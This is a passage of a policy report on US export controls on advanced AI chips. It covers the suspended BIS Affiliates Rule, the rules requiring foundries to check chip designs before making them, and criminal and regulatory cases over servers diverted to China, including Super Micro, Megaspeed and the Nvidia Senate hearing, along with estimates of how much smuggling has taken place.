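| Specially Designated Nationals (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings with Americans, and property in their hands | In force |

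Financial sanctions mainly bind Americans and transactions that pass through the United States, while BIS's controls also bind foreign resellers.

### The trade truce and the suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On October 30, 2025, the US and Chinese presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a trade truce. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, and provided for it to return automatically a year later.

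BIS had also issued a temporary license that let sellers keep supplying many of the newly covered affiliates in partner countries until about the end of November 2025. The rule was suspended before that license expired, so those sales never needed an individual license under it.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, through January 10, 2027. BIS then extended the suspension to the same date in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9. It gave no reason and left the public comments on the original rule for some future rulemaking. The notice uses both "until" and "through" January 10, so the rule could return on January 10 or 11 unless BIS acts again.

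That date still stood in early December 2026. China had meanwhile extended its suspension of a 2024 policy against licensing exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026), the new end date is January 27, 2027, more than two weeks after the Affiliates Rule is due to resume.

### What sellers must still do

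The lists themselves remain in force. The dealer in California still needs a license to send a listed company any product that the company's entry covers, and may not use an unlisted subsidiary to get goods to a listed parent. If the dealer knows that the Malaysian assembler will pass its servers to a listed owner, the owner is an end user and the dealer needs a license. The headquarters test still applies to AI chips, and the rules on supercomputers and military users still apply to ordinary processors. OFAC's own 50 percent rule also remains in force.

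Lawyers disagree about whether Red Flag 29 still applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the red flag's duty applies despite the suspension. But BIS suspended "all changes" the Affiliates Rule had made to its regulations, and Red Flag 29 was one of them. The older duty to resolve warning signs still holds, and a listed shareholder can be a warning sign. The specific requirement to obtain a license when the size of the stake can't be determined is suspended.

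### Shell companies and ownership records

BIS's main argument for the rule is that listed companies can set up new businesses faster than officials can list them. The committee has to identify each new company, gather facts and vote before BIS publishes an entry. BIS said it often had to issue further rules to catch affiliates of companies it had already listed. An ownership test covers a new subsidiary from the day it is founded. With the rule suspended, BIS is again listing companies individually. In November 2026 it listed the data-center company Megaspeed and six affiliates by name, according to Tom's Hardware (*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

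An owner can still avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent or transferring shares to a friendly party that is not listed. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would catch more evasion but also cover more companies in which a listed party is only an investor.

The rule also excludes companies in the United States, so it would not cover Inspur's California affiliate, Aivres Systems, even if Inspur owned all of it. Aivres was called Inspur Systems until after the 2023 listing. Accounts of its ownership differ. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* cites court filings that describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, another name listed in the March 2025 entry for Inspur Electronic Information Industry. Asia Times reported that Inspur held a 33 percent stake.

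The Times found from trade records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The buyers included data centers that serve the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. The records do not show that restricted chips reached China illegally, but they show that Aivres, a Chinese-linked company, kept buying and shipping advanced servers after BIS listed its parent group. Neither the Entity List nor the Affiliates Rule would have prevented it from doing so.

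The main objection to the rule is the burden on honest sellers. An exporter can check a name in seconds against the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the main lists. Under the Affiliates Rule, that list would no longer include every restricted company, so an exporter would have to find out who owns each foreign customer and who owns the owners. BIS acknowledged that this could take more time and money, especially for privately held companies, and that some countries make accurate ownership data hard to get. The seller would still be liable for a mistake. BIS replied that exporters should already be checking ownership because of OFAC's rule, and that they could buy the information from private screening services.

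BIS expected 245 more license applications a year. It estimated that each form would take 29.4 minutes, which adds up to about 120 hours a year for exporters. That total leaves out most of the work, which would be on sales that turn out not to need a license.

Another objection to the Affiliates Rule is that it reaches thousands of Chinese subsidiaries and so gives Beijing a reason to retaliate using its control over minerals. China's rare-earth restrictions came in October 2025, soon after the rule took effect. The timing alone does not prove that the rule provoked them, but China was willing to suspend them in return for the rule's suspension.

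### A security rule as a bargaining chip

In September 2025 BIS wrote that the legally distinct standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security or foreign policy interests. Six weeks later it went back to that standard. It said it would keep evaluating the risks from unlisted affiliates during the suspension, but did not argue that the danger had passed.

There is a security argument for the exchange. American manufacturers need rare earths, and the government may have judged that access to them mattered more than a year of ownership checks. The United States also kept the rule available and can offer to suspend it again each time the truce expires. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that the rule will remain a negotiating tool whether or not it returns in January.

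But this use of the rule weakens it as a control. Listed companies know its exact terms and will have had 14 months to move subsidiaries below the threshold. Exporters have to pay for ownership checks that may not be required, or risk being unprepared if the rule returns. *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), advice to exporters from the law firm Dechert, recommends a "proportionate readiness plan" instead of assuming another delay. China has learned that it can bargain over a US security control, which gives it a reason to try to bargain over others.

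## Chips made for Huawei and the checks on foundries

A company on the Entity List that cannot buy chips under its own name can have another company order them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, has been on the list since 2019, and since 2020 a version of the foreign direct product rule has covered chips that foreign factories make for it. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, a processor for AI data centers, and found silicon made by TSMC inside. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, had reportedly ordered it from TSMC.

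### From Sophgo to Huawei

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips made at 7 nanometers or below with possible AI uses. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC has said it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

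The published estimates of how many chips reached Huawei come from members of Congress and private analysts. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that nearly three million chips were made for a Huawei shell company (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He was counting dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's later Ascend 910C processor combines two dies, so three million would make at most 1.5 million processors. In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and said they were delivered in 2023 and 2024 (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

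Huawei kept the dies it had received before the shipments stopped. A year after its first discovery, TechInsights found TSMC parts in the 910C too, along with parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. According to Taiwan News, the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, which would be $1 billion for transactions worth $500 million. A $1 billion fine would be more than three times the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023 for supplying Huawei, and about four times the $252 million that the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* ranks the latter as the second-highest stand-alone BIS penalty. In December 2025 Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for holding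 TSMC accountable, but in August 2026 he still called the $1 billion penalty "potential".

TSMC could be liable even if Sophgo hid Huawei's part in the orders. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei covers a foreign-made chip only if the seller knows, or is aware of a high probability, that Huawei is a party to the deal or will use the chip. But a chip above the 3A090 thresholds needed a license for China whoever ordered it, so TSMC could have violated the rules by sending one to Sophgo there without a license.

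### What a foundry can see

TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The designer sends a layout file, and the foundry prints the layout on wafers. The foundry may then package the dies (mount and seal them so that they can go on a circuit board) or send them to a specialist packager, which the rules call an OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" company. The designer sells the finished chips, usually to customers the foundry never deals with.

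Before 2025 a foundry mostly relied on what the designer told it about a chip's performance. In the preamble to its foundry due diligence rule, BIS (2025) explained why this had not worked. Designers can lie, and a foundry's contract may forbid it to study a customer's design file. Even with the file, it is hard to work out how fast the chip will run. If another company does the packaging, the customer can have several modest dies combined into one powerful processor after they leave the foundry.

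In October 2023, BIS had given foundries a rough test, Red Flag 19, under which a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI processors use) probably needed a license. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the thresholds in 3A090. The figures for Nvidia's H100 support this. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip with about 24 billion transistors would reach the main threshold of 4,800.

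### The January 2025 presumption

The foundry due diligence rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It requires foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to a memory chip) made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below belongs in 3A090.a and was designed for data centers. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes this as a rebuttable presumption, which stands until someone produces the required evidence against it.

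BIS chose measures that are hard for a customer to fake. A foundry knows which process it is using and can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the die and the density of the process. At the H100's density of about 98 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of about 305 square millimeters would hold 30 billion transistors.

There were three ways to rebut the presumption:

- A designer that BIS trusted could vouch for its own chip.
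- If the foundry packaged the chip itself, it could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on a BIS list could confirm the same thing.

The transistor count covers the whole package, so a customer gains nothing by splitting a large design into small dies if an honest packager combines them. BIS therefore accepts confirmations only from packagers it has approved. According to 이 (2026), a reporter for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, the list has 24 companies, six of them Korean, and mainly small and medium-sized designers without BIS approval used the transistor-count routes.

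Trusted designers are either approved or authorized. Approved designers have applied to BIS and been added to a published list. The End-User Review Committee, which also runs the Entity List, decides which applicants to add. Authorized designers qualify without an individual decision. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in country group A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies. They must not be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent based there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to BIS.

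BIS meant authorization to be temporary. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has also had to apply for approved status to count as authorized, and its authorization expires 180 days after it applies. On those terms, a company that applied on April 13 would have lost its authorization on October 10 unless BIS had approved it by then.

### A presumption without a license requirement

The January 2025 rule set out how foundries should classify chips but did not require a license. For most countries, the license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published a day earlier. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that a chip for an unvetted designer in Singapore was in 3A090.a but needed no license.

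Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July that the announcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of its force. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be a violation. Warren replied that he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement, which was supposed to catch such sales before anyone knew the buyer was a front.

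Moolenaar made much the same complaint in August but called the problem an ambiguity. He wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. Neither letter identified a chip that had reached China through the gap, and both included requests to BIS for records or a briefing that might show whether any had. Moolenaar suggested that BIS formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and put a separate worldwide requirement for foundries into section 744.23, and BIS did both in November.

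### The November 2026 changes

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is mostly about renting chips in foreign data centers, but it also affects foundries. Designers with ties to certain countries can no longer use the transistor-count routes, and a 3A090.a chip needs a license for any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The first change applies to designers located in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, including Malaysia, that BIS added to the license requirement in November. It also applies to designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The National Law Review points out that location and parentage are separate tests, so foundries have to check both. A German company's design office in Singapore is covered because of its location, and a Chinese company's office in Munich is covered because of its parent.

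| Designer | How a foundry could rebut the presumption before | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Designer's statement | Designer's statement |
| Authorized | Designer's statement, with reports to BIS | Designer's statement, with reports to BIS |
| Neither, no tie to a covered country | Transistor count | Transistor count |
| Neither, tied to a covered country | Transistor count | No route; license needed |

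Suppose a Malaysian startup designs a security-camera chip with two billion transistors, has TSMC make it at 16 nanometers and sells it to a camera maker in Japan. Even if the chip matched the H100's performance per transistor, its TPP would be only about 400. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and ship it. Now TSMC must treat it as a data-center chip and get a license, although the buyer is in a close US ally. The startup can't become authorized, because Malaysia is not in an eligible group, so its only other option is to apply for approval.

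The change also affects countries that are not accused of routing chips to China. Holland & Knight points to Israel, which has a large chip design industry but is outside groups A:1 and A:5. Israeli designers cannot be authorized, and the law firm expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

TSMC said it was aware of the new rules and would comply where they applied. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the company is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license. Chinese designers will mostly be left with its older 28- and 40-nanometer processes. Nikkei Asia, cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that TSMC had also held shipments for designers outside China while it checked whether they complied.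 TSMC has not confirmed the wider pause.

### Moving the burden of proof

Most end-use rules depend on what the seller knows, and a seller knows little if the buyer lies. For advanced chips, the foundry due diligence rule puts the burden on the foundry, which needs evidence before it ships. A customer's false description of its chip is not enough. BIS does not have to show that TSMC suspected Sophgo, or that Sophgo was working for Huawei.

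The presumption also makes front companies less useful. Under the Entity List, a newly registered company can buy until officials find it. A new shell company in Singapore, by contrast, is not on the list of approved designers, so a foundry needs a license to make an advanced chip for it. 이 reports that the November change was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and splitting their designs to stay under the transistor limit.

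The rule's main drawback is that honest new companies also start without approval. Large designers can afford export lawyers, and some were on the approved list from the start. A startup may lose its production slot or its investors while it waits for a committee in Washington. One of Nikkei's sources said the rule would hit "many emerging startups in many Asian nations". Designers use the 16-nanometer process, which is about ten years old, for phones, televisions and cars, so many of the chips now held for checks have nothing to do with AI training. Foundries and packagers also lose orders, and the Korean industry fears for Samsung's foundry business and the six approved packagers.

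Foundries also have reason to be stricter than the rule requires. TSMC risks a penalty of twice the value of the sale if it wrongly ships a chip, but it loses only the order if it wrongly refuses one. That may explain the reported delays for designers outside China.

As with chip-making tools, the burden of checks is easier to defend here than it would be for ordinary server processors. Few companies can make chips at 16 nanometers or below, they deal directly with their customers, and making a new chip takes months, which leaves time for checks. TSMC also has the technical staff to measure the chips it makes.

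The presumption is less effective against a front company in a trusted country. If a Chinese buyer hides behind nominal owners in Taiwan or Japan, the new company can look like an authorized designer, at least until its 180 days run out. The foundry would have to rely on the company's own paperwork and would again be checking ownership records that may be false. Designers on the approved list could also misdescribe a chip, though they would risk losing their place on the list.

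The rule also doesn't stop Chinese companies from designing AI chips. The National Law Review lists foreign foundries as one of three routes by which Chinese companies got advanced computing power, along with rented data centers and diverted hardware. Closing the foundry route gives Chinese designers a reason to use domestic factories, even if those factories are worse than TSMC's.

BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and could narrow it without giving up much of its protection. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip needs about eight billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest score that either main paragraph of 3A090 covers. BIS could let foundries and approved packagers clear any chip well below that count, whoever designed it. The limit would need that margin because a processor built only for AI might get more performance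 from each transistor than the H100 does, and BIS would have to lower the limit as designs improved. The Malaysian camera chip would no longer need a license, but a front company still couldn't order anything like an Ascend.

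## Diverted servers: the criminal cases and the Megaspeed investigation

A foundry can lawfully make a chip for Nvidia and a server maker can lawfully sell it to a company in Malaysia, but the chip can still end up in a Chinese data center. Officials call this diversion. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

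US prosecutors had brought about six such cases by early December 2026, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of the rest, including most of the largest sums, is still alleged.

### A dormant company in Texas

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014, and the company was inactive for ten years. In October 2024 it began buying H100 and H200 processors from a supplier in North Carolina. Its office was a vacant suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. By May 2025 Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export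 on October 10, 2025. He faced up to ten years in prison, and sentencing was due on February 18, 2026.

The $160 million includes chips that never reached China. Prosecutors think about $50 million worth did. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the AI research group Epoch AI, counts 1,776 chips as having arrived, based on the plea agreement. That works out at about $28,000 each.

Hsu sent the chips through Singapore and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China without the required license. He had acknowledged in writing that they could not leave the United States without one. His paperwork for the first shipment described the goods as "Computer Servers". An order for tens of millions of dollars of processors from a company with an empty office and ten years of inactivity is a strong red flag, but the first sale, worth $10.8 million, went through. Commerce Department agents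 stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought Nvidia processors through front buyers, who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. Workers at US warehouses then allegedly put a made-up brand name on the chips, and the export papers listed them as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, before it could be exported.

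### Servers sold through Southeast Asia

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, some of them to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents showing end users in Malaysia and Singapore. Exports of these servers to either country did not require a US license.

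One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterward an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. They did not charge or name the company. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three men had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from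 the United States to Taiwan and on to the buyer's country, and a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of this. They allege that at least $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, they also allege that the buyer could not store or use the servers it ordered, and that most of them went to China.

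The scheme allegedly got past several checks. Super Micro's compliance staff received false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user. When the staff audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, they saw non-working replicas because the real servers had already left. Sun later staged some of the replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 and made false statements to the officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer before the charges became public.

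Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on November 2, 2026. Chang was still a fugitive that fall. Super Micro says it knew nothing of the scheme and has cut ties with all three men.

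Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Press reports name Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies. US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its orders required, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, a model in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. At 1,000 watts for each B200 and 700 for each older chip, the processors alone would draw 68 megawatts, so the 100-megawatt figure is plausible.

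Nvidia replied that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation" was an opportunity, not a red flag, and that companies can use servers as collateral to raise money for data centers. New firms sometimes buy equipment before they have a building. But a firm planning to use that much of Thailand's capacity would need a site and a power supply, and a seller could ask to see the contracts for both.

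The smaller cases follow similar routes. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia processors to China illegally, allegedly through Malaysia and Thailand (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Three others allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship through Thailand (Justice Department, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Courts have sentenced few defendants so far. In June 2026, a federal court in California gave a Chinese national one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

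### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges in August 2026 over 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers, worth roughly $40 million, reached China. The local buyer, Flying Tiger, was supposed to install the servers in space it rented from the data-center operator Chief Telecom.

Nvidia and Super Micro sent people to inspect that space in September 2025. According to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, prosecutors accuse a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch of hiding from the inspectors that Flying Tiger had only a price quotation, not a lease, and that the space could not hold 130 servers. He also allegedly pressed Nvidia to speed up the deal before the review was finished. A Chief Telecom manager who is also on trial denies any crime and compares his company's role to a landlord's.

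The last 56 servers never left Taiwan. The smugglers declared Japan as the destination, and Taiwanese customs asked for a routine export permit for strategic goods. Officials noticed forged information in the application, and the scheme failed. The two manufacturers had earlier let these servers through after a visit.

Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud in 2025. Transformer reported that the charges stemmed from evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. A fraud case depends on whether the defendants lied to a seller, so even a conviction might not establish where the chips went. The Taiwanese defendants likewise face charges of forgery and breach of trust. Foreign prosecutors enforce their own countries' laws, and a breach of the EAR may not be a crime under those laws.

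Singapore has since widened its inquiries. Its Home Affairs Ministry said on November 13, 2026, that it was investigating possible false declarations in server purchases and that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has responded to the authorities' requests.

### Megaspeed

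Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in 2023, which gave it priority access to new chips, and named Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners". By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. That made it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

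Megaspeed's ownership is unclear. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which gets most of its funding from the US government, traced a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. A Chinese parent company would trigger the headquarters test, and sales to Megaspeed could then have needed licenses even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If wealthy Chinese individuals owned Megaspeed through a Singapore parent, that alone would not trigger the test.

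When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors. That leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of what Megaspeed had imported. These chips have not necessarily gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before being set up. But he also said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Megaspeed blocked some inspections, so Nvidia cannot tell whether the unaccounted-for chips are still in boxes.

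The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to US officials cited in IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List in November 2026. The Justice Department is also investigating. GZERO Media describes an allegation that servers Megaspeed acquired ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

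### Nvidia's leadership and the Senate hearing

The Megaspeed investigation became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, when The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge* reports that US intelligence officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing denied. Prosecutors have brought no public charges against her. Jensen Huang says he gave her no sensitive information and does not believe she was a spy.

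The relationship matters for export controls because it gave the head of the supplier an undisclosed tie to a large customer under investigation. Huang testified that it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, that he told neither the board nor the government, and that he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation at some point in 2024. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, during the relationship, which counts against the idea that the relationship protected Megaspeed.

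Huang resigned on November 12. On November 17 the chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back, and Nvidia formed a board committee on national security and export control. The board unanimously reinstated him on November 23, after President Trump publicly urged it to. The directors said information from senior US officials had satisfied them that his return posed no national security risk, according to The Tech Portal's *Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia CEO* (2026). A separate committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Nvidia has described that inquiry as concerning Huang, and its findings may not explain where Megaspeed's missing processors are. Nvidia says it is looking into that question itself.

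Nvidia had long resisted conceding that its chips were being smuggled, but Huang did so at the December 3 hearing. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He said the smuggling happened several sales down the chain, among his customers' customers, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, including affiliates it had learned about from recent press reports. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but the statement did not cover Megaspeed.

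Nobody at the top of Nvidia seems to have accepted responsibility for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang told them in a closed-door House interview on December 1 that the general counsel, Tim Teter, was in charge of it. Teter told them the next day that he was not. Nvidia is now looking for a chief compliance officer. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use software that reports where their chips are, and will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

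Huang's earlier statements are harder to reconcile with his testimony. He told senators that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", but in May of that year he said publicly that there was no evidence of it. A letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a second such statement on November 20, 2025, five months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department announced the Florida case the same day. Warren has accused Huang of lying, according to Eastland. A more charitable reading is that Huang did not regard his suspicions as evidence, but investors and officials who heard "no evidence" in November would hardly have guessed that Nvidia had cut off its largest customer in the region over blocked inspections.

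### How many chips have reached China

The newest and highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2026 it calculated that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The figure comes from the firm's model of where AI chips are made and sent, and excludes the slower chips that Nvidia designed for lawful sale in China. SemiAnalysis has not published a number of chips, but it says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

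Tom's Hardware converted the 1.5 gigawatts into chip counts. If the processors alone used all of that power, it would correspond to 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each or about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each. If the figure also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, and each B200 accounts for 1,500 watts, the total falls to one million B200s.

In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that China drove more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. The figure can't be used to estimate smuggling because it also includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may be lawful.

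Epoch AI's April 2026 study explains its method in far more detail. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the amount of computing power that one H100 provides, and estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 of them into China by the end of 2025. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers reached the figure by two routes and combined the results, giving more weight to the first:

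- They listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. They discounted the total for claims that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gave about 530,000.
- They multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one moves in a year, using press reports, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

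The first route depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also depends on two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), which make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. If Megaspeed's missing processors turned out not to have been diverted, that total would fall by nearly 40 percent. Epoch AI allows for this by counting anything from none to all of them as diverted.

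| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None published |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |

The last three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. The analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took its seller numbers for 2024 from the same work. SemiAnalysis' figure is much higher. Epoch AI's case list counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s, so 1.5 million B200s would equal some 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the top of Epoch AI's range. Shipments in 2026 or the inclusion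 of cooling in the figure might explain part of the difference, but SemiAnalysis has not published enough to confirm either.

Public records capture very little of this trade. C4ADS searched them and found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the total.

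### Nvidia's "drop in the ocean"

Epoch AI's central estimate of diverted computing power, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power but would be about a third of the stock in China. Nvidia has described diversion as a "drop in the ocean", which is defensible as a share of its worldwide business. China's share is more relevant because the controls exist to limit what China has. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

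Nvidia has also argued that large-scale smuggling is impractical. Fortune reported that in May 2025 Huang pointed out that one of its flagship systems weighs nearly two tons. But companies ship heavier goods every day, and the Taiwanese smugglers allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers. Most of the servers in the criminal cases are also smaller than the system Huang described, which holds 72 processors.

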